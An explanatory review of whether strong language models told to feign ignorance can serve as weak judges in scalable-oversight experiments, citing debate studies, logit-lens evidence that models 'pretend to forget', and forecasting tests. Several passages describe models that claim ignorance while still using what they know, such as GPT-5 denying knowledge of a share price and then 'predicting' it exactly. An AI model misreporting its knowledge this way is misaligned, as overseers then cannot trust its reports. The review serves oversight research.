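# Prompting strong language models to feign ignorance when judging oversight tasks

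## Why oversight experiments need judges who know less

Researchers who study how to supervise AI systems often need a judge that knows less than the systems it judges. One way to get such a judge is to instruct a capable language model to act as if it lacked some knowledge. Suppose two models debate whether the gas xenon ever forms compounds. One argues that it does, which chemists have known since 1962. The other argues that it doesn't, because xenon is a noble gas and noble gases do not react. A third model, told to judge as a layperson with no training in chemistry would, picks the right side. But this model very probably saw the answer in its training, so the researcher cannot tell from the verdict whether the judge relied on the arguments or on its memory.

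The judge in this example feigns ignorance (some papers call this "simulated ignorance"). It has the knowledge but has been instructed to answer as if it did not. A genuinely ignorant judge never had the knowledge, for example because the event in question happened after its training. An experiment that uses this instruction assumes that feigned ignorance can substitute for genuine ignorance.

### Scalable oversight and its protocols

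Developers train AI assistants partly on human ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. This requires raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters can't, the training rewards models for sounding truthful, whether or not they are. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that avoid this problem. *Confirmation bias* (2025) defines it as protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one.

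An experiment on scalable oversight needs a gap in ability or knowledge between the judge and the systems it judges. It also needs an answer key to measure how often the judge is right. These requirements conflict because questions with settled answers often have published answers, which a strong model acting as the judge may well have seen in training.

Most of the experiments compare three arrangements. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer and the judge, who can usually ask it questions, decides whether to believe it. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline and had the consultant argue for the wrong answer half of the time, to imitate a bad case of training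 on human ratings. Their judges and main debaters were people. The judges reached the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. In direct answering, the judge sees the question and the candidate answers but no arguments.

The other two results are hard to interpret without direct answering, which measures how accurate the judge is on its own. The difference in accuracy between direct answering and debate shows what the debate added, and a judge that already knows the answers leaves almost no difference to measure. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) built their questions around ten scientific and technological developments that they expected few members of the public to know well. Five commercial models, given no instruction about what to believe, still chose the right one of two statements about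 85% to 93% of the time before reading any of the debate.

### Why the judge is a model at all

A person who has never studied chemistry is an obvious choice of judge for a chemistry question, and several teams have recruited human judges, but the work is slow. Michael and colleagues gathered 413 debates and consultancies from 19 participants between February and August 2023. The experiments in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) took more than a thousand hours of annotators' time. People also remember what they have read, so Khan and colleagues could not show a judge a second question about the same story, which left them with 200 usable questions for all their human experiments. A model keeps no memory between runs, so it can judge the same question under any number of conditions.

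Carro and colleagues analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used models instead of human judges expressly to save money and iterate faster. Their study used about five million model calls.

Training is a further reason to use model judges, because verdicts that serve as a reward signal have to arrive quickly and in great numbers. In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that a single attempt at a long task can now run to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), far too much for a human to grade in time. They expect developers to use the current generation of models to grade the next. On that view, the judge in an experiment may represent last year's model rather than a layperson, in which case it should lack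 only the knowledge that last year's model lacked, not everything a layperson doesn't know.

### Three ways to make a model judge weak

Khan and colleagues weakened their judges by hiding the story that each question was about. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and the stories were science fiction of about 7,000 tokens. The debaters could read the story. The judge saw only the question, two candidate answers and the arguments, and had a tool that marked a debater's quotation as verified if it matched the story word for word. Model judges got 48% of the questions right when they answered directly, 54% after consultancy and 76% after debate. Human judges got 60%, 78% and 88%. A model judge that could read the whole story got 92.5%.

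The 48% is about what guessing between two options would give, which is decent evidence that the judge lacked the information the experimenters had withheld. It could have had that information from training, because the stories are in the public domain. Michael and colleagues had warned a year earlier that GPT-4 had probably seen them, so a model judge might rely on its memory of the story instead of the debate. Experimenters can remove information from the prompt, the text that the model reads as input, but this doesn't remove what the model learned in training, which is stored in numbers called weights.

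Hiding a text only works if the decisive knowledge is in a text, which is not the case for the xenon question. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also objected that the restriction is artificial, because future systems will probably exceed people in mathematics, logic, creativity and factual knowledge, not just in having read a document. Khan and colleagues concede that access to information is the only difference between strong and weak participants in their set-up.

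The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues therefore relied mainly on smaller models. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and consultants, and the judges included three weaker models, Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, on nine tasks that ranged from reading comprehension to mathematics and questions with images. Debate beat consultancy throughout but did not always beat direct answering. On the text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with a debate to read, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no statistically significant gain, and Gemma 7B did worse than when it answered directly. Gemma gained nothing from debate on the hidden-text tasks either. The researchers thought Gemma was probably too weak to learn much from the arguments.

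If that reading is right, it shows a drawback of using small models as judges. They know less, but they are also worse at following an argument, noticing a contradiction or discounting a confident tone. When a small judge doesn't benefit from a debate, the experimenter can't easily tell whether the debate was bad or the judge was. Khan and colleagues had run into the same problem when Claude 2 judged debates between GPT-4 debaters on general-knowledge exams. Claude 2 did no better with the debates than without them, and they suspected that it was limited by its ability to deliberate.

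All of those models are now obsolete, and the percentages are best read as history. The use of a lesser model as judge has outlived them:

- Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had Claude Opus 4.5 judge Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash judge Gemini 3.1 Pro on logic puzzles, and tested three pairs of open models on programming problems. The gap is considerable in places: alone, Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the puzzles and Gemini 3.1 Pro 62.5%. Debate gave more accurate verdicts than consultancy in three of the five pairings and made no difference in the other two.
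- Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the paper behind the blog post, trained a model on mathematics with rewards from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that they kept unchanged. The trainee began slightly below its judge on the task and soon overtook it. They chose this asymmetry on purpose, to model a supervisor less capable than the system it evaluates.
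- Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 debate before judges that ranked lower on public benchmarks, from small open models up to GPT-5.2.

The remaining option is to keep a strong model as the judge and tell it to feign ignorance. None of these recent studies relies on that as its main way to weaken the judge, though some papers use related instructions. Carro and colleagues told some of their judges to hold a particular belief, and *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports on model judges with human-like personas. There is little direct evidence on simply telling judges to feign ignorance in oversight tasks, and much of the relevant evidence comes from neighbouring fields.

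### What the instruction looks like, and the case for it

The wording depends on what knowledge the experimenter wants the model to ignore. A cutoff instruction names a date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of forecasting, gives the example of asking a model about the 2024 US presidential election with the instruction "use only knowledge available before January 1, 2023". Other prompts rule out everything beyond the transcript. The judge prompt in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) tells the model it is an expert debate judge and adds, "Do not introduce outside knowledge or opinions." A role instruction, like the one in the xenon example, describes a person and leaves the model to infer what that person would not know.

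The judge prompt in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study is a borderline case. It includes the words "you haven't read the article", which is true as far as the prompt goes, because the experimenters had removed the article. The words are a request to pretend only if the model read the article during training.

Instructing a strong model to feign ignorance has two advantages. It is easy to set up, since it requires no recruitment, ethics approval or second model. It also lets an experimenter specify exactly what the judge should not know, which they cannot do by choosing a smaller model. For example, the prompt can ask for a judge who knows no chemistry but reads English well and can do arithmetic, or one who knows the world only as it stood on a certain day.

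The instruction's most important advantage is probably that, if it works, it leaves the judge's ability to reason intact. Khan and colleagues found that more capable judges picked the correct argument more often, whatever the strength of the debaters. Weaker judges tended to be misled by trivial features of an argument, and the researchers advised others to use nothing below GPT-4-Turbo, the best model available to them at the time. Hiding a text from the judge allows the strongest model to be the judge, which they considered a real advantage. Feigned ignorance could offer the same advantage for questions with no text to hide. It would give experimenters an intelligent but uninformed judge, like the person scalable oversight is supposed to help.

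There is also some evidence that role instructions move verdicts in the intended direction. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) compares models' answers to legal questions with those of lay people and of legal professionals from elite law schools. Models with personas resembled the lay people. This is encouraging, but it is limited evidence about the xenon judge, which has to lose track of a fact it has stored. A model can sound like a layperson about a contract just by weighing the considerations differently.

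### Leakage, overacting and the test of success

The instruction to feign ignorance can fail in two opposite ways. Leakage occurs when knowledge the judge was supposed to set aside influences its verdict. The xenon judge leaks if its memory of the chemistry tips it toward the true answer, even slightly, and even if its written explanation mentions only the debaters' arguments. Overacting occurs when the model answers less accurately than an ignorant judge would, because it simulates error or a false belief instead of a lack of knowledge. For example, a model overacts if it reasons that "a layperson would think noble gases never react" and therefore votes for the false answer every time. Someone who has no idea gets a two-option question right about half the time, but in Carro and colleagues' study, commercial models instructed to hold a false belief about the topic started out only about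 4% to 17% correct.

Li and colleagues propose a test for forecasting. If a prompt really suppresses what a model knows, the model should perform as it does when it truly doesn't know. Applied to oversight, this means that a judge feigning ignorance should reach the same verdicts as a judge that is genuinely ignorant but otherwise equal. The right comparison for the xenon judge would be a version of the same model that is equally good at following arguments but whose training data never mentioned xenon compounds. A smaller model is the wrong comparison because it differs in reasoning as well as knowledge.

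The two judges should also match on each question, choosing each answer at about the same rate over repeated runs, because equal average scores can hide the influence of knowledge. Suppose that both face 100 two-option questions with no arguments to read, and that the ignorant twin guesses and gets 50 right. The feigning judge knows all 100 answers. On 40 questions it fails to suppress its knowledge and answers correctly, on another 40 it overacts and answers wrongly, and on the last 20 it answers more or less at random and gets 10 right. It also scores 50, but its knowledge determined its answers to 80 of the questions.

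A judge's feigned ignorance has to hold both before and after it reads the arguments. The judge might guess convincingly when it sees only the question, then side with the truth as soon as a debater states it, because it recognises the answer. Its score on the question alone would make it look ignorant, and its improvement after the debate would seem to come from the debate. A judge that really didn't know the answer would sometimes be persuaded by a better speaker who was wrong.

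## How withheld knowledge can still reach a verdict

Knowledge in the xenon judge's weights can't be withheld by leaving it out of the prompt. An instruction to feign ignorance adds a sentence to the prompt but doesn't change the weights.

Some instructions make the problem worse by revealing the answer. If the prompt tells the judge to act as if it didn't know that xenon forms compounds, even a judge that had never learned any chemistry could read the answer in the prompt. Instructions that name a date or describe a layperson avoid this.

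### Why the answer changes more readily than the computation

A language model passes its prompt through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token, and the last layer's output gives the probabilities for the next token. A question about xenon and chemical bonds tends to call up whatever the model learned to associate with those words, even if an earlier sentence asks the model to feign ignorance. The instruction might prevent this, or it might leave the association intact and change only the final answer. The second seems easier to learn, because instruction-following training mostly rewards what models write.

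Some evidence from inside models suggests that the second happens. In *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024) trained two sizes of Llama 2 and one Mistral model to withhold answers on request. The prompt put a word between special markers. If the word was "Paris", the model should reply "forgot" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is, and if it was "Japan", the model should answer normally. On questions about real authors, the smaller Llama model replied "forgot" in 85% of the cases where it should have, and correctly answered 80% of the others. The researchers then decoded the hidden state at each layer as if it were the last, a technique called the logit lens. The right answer already appeared in the middle layers, and "forgot" overtook it only in the final one. They concluded that the models "pretend to forget".

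This evidence is only suggestive for a judge that has been prompted but not trained. Takashiro and colleagues trained their models to give one fixed reply, and a late switch to that reply may just be the easiest way to satisfy such training. Without the training, a plain instruction never got any of the three models to reply "forgot", so the study could not examine the internals of a model that successfully pretended from a prompt alone. The request to forget Paris also contains the word "Paris", so some of what the logit lens picked up may have come from the prompt. The right answer was also seldom the leading candidate, and a score that counts the layers where it ranked first averaged below 0.5 in every configuration.

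Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, did study untrained models, but instructed the eight open models to answer multiple-choice questions contrary to what they knew. Dingeto computed the average difference between a model's hidden states at right and wrong options on questions it could answer honestly, then used this to guess which option the model recognised as right on other questions. The guesses were right 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 28% to 40% on questions the model didn't know. When Dingeto instead applied unlearning, further training meant to remove knowledge, the figure for one model fell from 85% to 39%, close to the level for unknown questions. However, a model that feigns ignorance doesn't obviously need to keep track of the right answer, as a lying model must in order to avoid it.

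An instruction to disregard something can work partially. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Claude models to write a sentence while not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Most of them still represented the word more strongly than baseline, but less strongly than when told to think about it. In Claude Opus 4.1 this representation had faded by the final layer, while in the older Claude 3 models it had not. The prompt names the word here too, and an unrelated word is much simpler to suppress than a belief about chemistry.

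Hidden states show what knowledge is available to a judge, but not whether its verdict used that knowledge. The closest evidence on whether it did comes from judges that grade answers against a key. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) told thirteen models to mark an answer correct if it matched a supplied reference, then swapped in wrong references. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 98.5% to 49.8%. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement matched what the judge believed, so the models could do the task. Stronger wording reduced GPT-4o's loss from 48.7 points to 34.1, while asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2.

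GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points in the same test, so newer models may be much better at following the prompt over their own knowledge. It's unclear how far this carries over to feigned ignorance, because a reference answer gives the judge something to use in place of what it knows, and the xenon judge gets no such replacement.

### Four routes from the weights to the verdict

Suppose the debater arguing against the true answer in the xenon debate explains that noble gases don't react because they have a full outer shell of electrons. A judge told to feign ignorance could still choose the true answer by recalling it, recognising it, finding it more plausible without being able to say why, or spotting the flaw in the opposing argument.

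The question alone can make a judge recall a relevant fact. If it reminds the judge that chemists made a xenon compound in 1962, the judge leans toward the true side before it reads any argument. Strong models know many facts that they could recall this way. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the text that originally preceded it, and as known if the model could answer several differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without a reasoning step they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. In models built for reasoning, a reasoning step recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they had missed. A judge that reasons before its verdict therefore probably has more knowledge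 to suppress.

A judge that doesn't recall a fact may still recognise it. Suppose the judge doesn't think of 1962 until a debater mentions it, and the claim then matches something in its weights. A real layperson would hear only one more assertion by someone trying to win. Recognition is often easier for models than recall. Calderon and colleagues asked some questions in reverse, giving the detail and asking for the subject, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis). GPT-5 recalled 74% of its stored facts when asked this way and 83% when asked in the usual direction. When the models could choose from a list, the reverse questions were no harder.

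Two other studies found similar gaps. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), additional training cut a model's score on open trivia questions from 63.1% to 43.8% but barely changed its multiple-choice accuracy. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gave 16 models just the first token of the right answer, which corrected a large share of their errors. The models could recognise the beginnings of correct answers that they rarely found on their own. This matters for debate because one side always states the true answer, usually with names and dates.

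The judge may also find the true side more plausible without recalling or recognising any specific fact. Its training text contained many sentences in which xenon bonds with fluorine, so it gives the statement that xenon forms compounds a higher probability than its denial. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports an extreme case in which a model ranked a correct answer above every wrong candidate but never produced it in 1,000 attempts. However, hidden knowledge may be less common than some studies suggest. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that, for answers a model writes freely, ten simple features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as readings of the model's hidden states. Where hidden knowledge does exist, it's hard to see how an instruction would remove it, since the judge can't set aside a fact it hasn't identified.

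Finally, a judge's related knowledge can affect the verdict by exposing flaws in the false argument. Suppose the judge manages to ignore everything it knows about xenon compounds. It still knows other chemistry, including that a full outer shell makes an atom less reactive but not completely inert, and that fluorine can pull electrons from atoms that hold them very tightly. The opponent's case therefore looks weak, and the true side wins by default.

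It is unclear where the instruction should draw the line here. A layperson who knows no chemistry could also object that "noble gases do not react" merely restates the opponent's conclusion. That objection requires only logic, which the experimenter wants the judge to keep using. The instruction has to prevent the objection based on fluorine and allow the one based on circularity, although the same model produces both and they favour the same side.

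### A simple model of one verdict

How much leftover knowledge does it take to change a verdict? One way to think about this is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of the true answer divided by the probability of the false one. Zero means the judge is undecided, and positive numbers favour the truth. The judge's log-odds for the true answer after the debate are

s × k + e

where k comes from the judge's own knowledge, e comes from the transcript, and s is the share of the knowledge that remains after the instruction. A genuinely ignorant judge has s = 0. A judge that ignores the instruction entirely has s = 1, and one that overacts has s below 0, because its knowledge of the truth pushes it toward the false answer. The sum follows Bayes' rule, in which independent pieces of evidence add up when expressed as log-odds.

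Suppose that the xenon judge, on its own, would be 95% confident that xenon forms compounds. The odds are 19 to 1, so k = ln 19 = 2.94. Suppose also that the opponent is the better speaker and the transcript is misleading, with e = −1. The ignorant judge ends up with log-odds of −1, so it gives the true answer a 27% probability and picks the wrong side. If the instruction removes half of the knowledge (s = 0.5), the feigning judge ends up with log-odds of 1.47 − 1 = 0.47, so it gives the true answer a 62% probability and picks the right side.

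| Judge | s | Chance given to the truth, no arguments | Chance given to the truth, misleading debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all its knowledge | 1 | 95% | 87% |
| Feigns ignorance, half successfully | 0.5 | 81% | 62% |
| Genuinely ignorant | 0 | 50% | 27% |
| Overacts | −0.5 | 19% | 8% |

With these numbers, the verdict flips once s exceeds 0.34, so half is more than enough. If the judge had started out 99% confident, the threshold would be 0.22. The instruction therefore has to suppress a fact more completely when the model is more confident of it.

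The model is illustrative, with made-up numbers, and a single s can't represent all four routes properly. Recall and plausibility fit it best because they act before the debate begins. Recognition can raise s partway through the transcript, so an estimate from the question alone may be too low. Related knowledge alters e, since a judge that sees the flaw in the opponent's argument gives that argument less weight. In that case k and e are no longer independent, and even a judge with s = 0 for the fact about xenon would do better than an ignorant one.

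### People who know the answer

People also struggle to set aside what they know. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published in 1975), students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Telling them that a particular outcome had occurred raised their estimate for it by 10.8 percentage points on average, an effect known as hindsight bias.

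Another 80 students learned an outcome and had to answer as they would have without knowing it, much like a model given a cutoff instruction. Their estimates were still 9.2 points higher, which was not statistically significantly different from 10.8. Fischhoff also asked students to answer as others who didn't know the outcome had answered, which is more like a role instruction. Their estimates shifted by 8.7 points.

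Knowing the outcome also changed how the students read the evidence. Those who believed the British had won gave more weight to a sentence about British officers learning caution after sharp reverses, even when told to ignore the victory. Knowledge can similarly affect how a model judge weighs an argument.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication and two later failures. The successful one, a 2021 study of 890 people, repeated the experiment with the instruction to ignore the outcome.

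Psychologists have described a related effect, the curse of knowledge, in which people's knowledge distorts their judgement of what someone less informed believes. In *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007), Birch and Bloom described a girl, Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister moves the violin and rearranges the containers. Adults then estimated the probability that Vicki would look first in each container. Those who knew that the violin was now in the red container, which stood where the blue one had been, gave red an average of 34%, compared with 23% among those who knew only that the violin had moved. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, repeated the study seven times with larger samples and found an effect less than half as big (0.20 standard deviations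 instead of 0.47).

The size of the human effect evidently depends on the task, and language models don't necessarily work the way people do. But giving the same instruction to a chemist instead of a language model would not guarantee an ignorant judge for the xenon debate, so someone who never knew the answer is the safer choice.

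## Tests in which models pretend that it is an earlier date

There is no otherwise identical model that never learned about xenon compounds to compare with the xenon judge, but dates allow a similar comparison. A model whose training data end in September 2024 is genuinely ignorant of what happened in 2025, and it can be instructed to feign ignorance of what happened in 2023. The two cases differ only in the questions, since the model's reasoning ability is the same in both.

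Most of the tests come from researchers who use models to forecast. Checking forecasts of future events can take years, so the researchers would like to test models on past events by telling them to answer as if those events had not happened yet. None of these researchers had a model judge a debate, so their evidence about oversight is indirect.

A model trained only on text from before a chosen date would be an even better twin. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven such models on financial facts. The models scored near chance on facts from both before and after their cutoffs, so they are too small to stand in for a capable judge.

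The comparison also depends on knowing when a model's knowledge ends, and developers' stated cutoffs are unreliable. Jia (2026) found in *HindsightBench* that effective cutoffs came up to eight months before the stated ones. Qian and colleagues found a much larger gap for Llama 3.3 70B, whose accuracy on financial facts fell to chance after mid-2021, although Meta gives a cutoff of December 2023. A researcher who trusts the stated date will count some genuine ignorance as successful pretence, which makes the instruction look more effective than it is.

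### How much of the gap the instruction closes

Li and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They gave nine models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, 477 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. Of these, 201 resolved before the models' earliest training cutoff (April 2024) and 276 after the latest (January 2025). The models gave a probability for each question, with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. Every question resolved after that date, so a model following the instruction could not use any answers it knew.

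The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

(p − y)²

where p is the probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash, under the cutoff instruction, gave a 100% probability that a new country would join NATO in 2023. One did, so it scored 0. Its explanation cited the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments' ratifications, which it should have treated as unknown. It gave a 67% probability that a country would sign the Artemis Accords, an agreement on space exploration, in June 2025. None did, so it scored 0.67² = 0.45.

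If the instruction worked, a model should score about the same on both sets of questions. Without it, the models did much better on the earlier set, whose outcomes they had probably seen. The instruction closed 48% of this gap. All nine models still did better on the earlier set, even though their written reasoning seldom mentioned anything after the pretended date. The remaining gap averaged 0.064 for ordinary models and 0.086 for models trained to reason at length.

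The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, leaving gaps of 0.010 and 0.111. If those figures describe the same condition, the gaps before the instruction were about 0.11 and 0.17, so the models had a considerable advantage on business questions too. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of elections and wars is harder to suppress because the training data cover them so heavily.

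The 91% is not necessarily a success, though, because leakage on some questions and overacting on others can cancel out in an average.

### Were the later questions harder?

The later questions might have been harder, which could explain the gap without leakage. To check, Li and colleagues looked at the forecasts that Metaculus users made in the first two weeks of each question. The users scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one, a difference of only 0.011.

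The paper compares the human gap of 0.011 with a gap of 0.13 between model scores of 0.11 and 0.24, and labels the 0.11 as feigned ignorance. That label is probably wrong, because the paper elsewhere gives 0.11 as the score for models without the instruction, and 0.13 is close to the gap of 0.14 without it. Under the instruction, the reported gaps average about 0.07 across the nine models, or 52% of 0.14. The human gap should therefore be compared with about 0.07, which is still several times larger.

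The figures are also inconsistent with a summary diagram in the paper, which gives 0.11 without the instruction, 0.13 with it and 0.26 for genuine ignorance. On those numbers, the instruction closed only about 13% of the gap. A gap remains on either set of figures, but the 48% should be treated as approximate.

The human scores also leave open the possibility that a model might do worse on the later questions just because it had to look further ahead. Metaculus users forecast with current news, whereas a model that fully obeyed the instruction would forecast from January 2023, at most 15 months before the earlier questions resolved and at least two years before the later ones did.

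A second check avoids this problem by comparing two models on the same questions, from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to January 2025 according to Li and colleagues, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, with a cutoff of September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions that neither model had seen, GPT-5.1 did better, scoring 0.21 to DeepSeek's 0.23, so DeepSeek wasn't the better forecaster in general. Each model's error also jumped at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek.

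This is the most convincing evidence in the study, although it involves only two models and DeepSeek's cutoff is uncertain. Qian and colleagues note that the company has not published a cutoff, and in their test DeepSeek-V3.2's knowledge of financial facts ended in the same quarter as GPT-5's. DeepSeek's knowledge of major news may well have extended later than its knowledge of prices, which would fit the jump in January 2025.

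### Direct and indirect questions

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, found that success depends on how the forbidden knowledge bears on the question. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B strict prompts stating that the model's memory ended on a certain date and that it must assume it had never learned anything later. The questions were of the following kinds:

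- **Direct facts (675 questions).** The forbidden fact is the answer itself, such as who is president of the United States when the pretended date is in 2022.
- **Word meanings (303).** The model has to define a word that is new or has changed its meaning. With a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock.
- **Causally related facts (689).** A later event changed the answer, but the question doesn't mention that event. With a cutoff of 2018, a model should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it can't know about the pandemic that delayed them until 2021.

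The models switched to the answer that fitted the pretended date in about 82.5% of cases for direct facts and 19.2% for causally related facts. For word meanings, the figure was 70.0%, but this test was looser because it counted any movement towards the older definition.

The difference may arise partly because a direct question shows the model which fact to drop, and the model usually has an older answer to put in its place. The Olympics question instead requires the model to notice that "2021" depends on the pandemic, remember that the pandemic came after 2018, and work out what it would otherwise have expected. *TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) likewise says that prompts fail when the forbidden content is causally related to the prediction. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) says they fail because models can't reliably tell which of their knowledge is later than the date.

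Models that reason before answering did far better on the causal questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70% to 72% and OpenAI's o3 on 48% to 53%, compared with 13% to 20% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. This seems to conflict with the larger gaps that Li and colleagues found for reasoning models, but the measures differ. Gao and colleagues counted only whether the model switched between two options, while the Brier score also registers small shifts in probability. A model could deduce that the Olympics "should" be in 2020 and still be suspiciously confident about whether a ceasefire will hold.

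Judging a debate mostly resembles the causal questions. Suppose a researcher tells the xenon judge that it is 1961, the year before chemists made the first xenon compound. If the researcher asks whether anyone has made one, the judge can probably answer no. In a debate, though, it has to decide how convincing the arguments are. One debater might argue that fluorine attracts electrons strongly enough to bond even with xenon. A chemist in 1961 could reasonably have called this speculation, and the judge has to react the same way while knowing that the speculation was right. The researcher has asked it to forget a discovery, but hasn't specified how much less plausible that should make the argument seem.

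Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, similarly distinguish tasks whose answers don't depend on later events, such as finding the company's name in a document, from tasks that require judgement, such as deciding whether an article is optimistic or which risks in a report matter. They consider judgement tasks unsafe for any period the training data cover. For example, a 2007 article about house prices might have seemed optimistic at the time but look ominous to a model that has read about the 2008 crisis. Weighing two debaters' arguments is also a judgement task.

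### Tests with economic data

Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked it for US economic growth in each quarter. The model correctly placed growth above or below 2.5% in 97.6% of quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of later ones. For the handful of quarters after its real cutoff in October 2023, the figure was 40%.

The 98.0% figure comes from a test that put the instruction only in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. When the researchers repeated the instruction in the user's message, GPT-4o refused to answer for 38 of 51 later quarters and answered correctly for 69.2% of the rest. The instruction's wording and placement evidently matter. But much of the improvement came from refusals, and a debate judge must choose a side rather than refuse.

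They also argue that a forecast made under such an instruction can't show how the model would have forecast without the knowledge. A correct answer could come from skill or memory, and a wrong one could be an honest mistake or an imitation of what people wrongly believed at the time, which would be overacting. This is a good reason not to read much into any single answer, but comparing these forecasts with forecasts on questions from after the real cutoff can still show that the instruction fails on average.

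In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) looked for a subtler influence. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for each quarter's growth as first published and told it not to use later figures. If the model used no later figures, its errors should have been unrelated to the difference between the next quarter's actual growth and what professional forecasters had expected.

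A simple comparison found no relationship. But when the researchers controlled for current and past growth and for the forecasters' expectations, the model's estimate for a quarter was higher if the next quarter was surprisingly strong. Leaving these surprises out of the calculation increased the calculation's error by 21% for 1960–1989 and by 10% for the period since 1990, excluding 2020. The relationship wasn't significant in the full sample, which included the pandemic, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary. If the relationship is real, it resembles the hindsight bias of Fischhoff's students.

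Crane and colleagues also tested whether the model could identify when information became available. For each day in a 60-week period from January 2014, they asked it which month's figures were the latest available for 13 economic indicators. On 20.2% of days, most of its answers for at least one indicator named figures that had not yet been published. The opposite mistake, naming old figures when newer ones were out, was more common, and the model sometimes gave being conservative as its reason. Telling it to be less cautious made its answers about consumer prices less out of date, but it then cited unpublished figures more often and was less accurate overall. A judge with the same trouble, told to pretend that it is an earlier date, could both use information from after that date and feign ignorance of information from before it.

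Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, found a way to test obedience without knowing the right answer. One of their prompts supplied a few statistics, barred the use of any other knowledge from after May 2002, gave the current date as May 2005 and asked for the US interest rate a year later. They then moved the current date far into the future but kept the statistics and the cutoff the same. An obedient model should have made about the same forecasts both times, but every model they tested changed its forecasts.

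Naming a date may itself bring in unwanted knowledge. Jia gave models economic data with the date hidden, stated or falsified. In all six models from 2026, stating the date made forecasts for crisis months more pessimistic relative to those for calm years. Forecasts also became more pessimistic when Jia attached the date of a crisis to data from another time. The effect was absent in the three open models from 2024 for which Jia could measure it. Jia didn't test instructions to forget, but a cutoff instruction always contains a date, so newer models won't necessarily follow it better.

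The test by Qian and colleagues is closer to judging in one respect, because the right answer was among the options. They asked models about 2,226 facts, such as share prices and inflation rates, and had them say whether they already knew each answer or were predicting it. When told to assume an earlier date and answer as it would have at that time, GPT-5 claimed to know 1% of the answers, down from 39%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. For example, it denied knowing Intel's closing share price for January 2021 and then "predicted" 55.51, which was exactly right. While pretending it was the earlier date, it answered correctly on 83% of facts from the period it knew and 39% of later ones.

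GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B also stopped claiming to know, but their accuracy didn't fall, while DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed knowledge more often. The prompt didn't explicitly forbid using knowledge from after the pretended date, and a stricter prompt might have worked better. Even so, the result contrasts with Lee and colleagues' test, in which the prompt gave GPT-5 wrong reference answers to use in place of what it knew, and GPT-5 followed them almost perfectly.

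### The same instruction on different tasks

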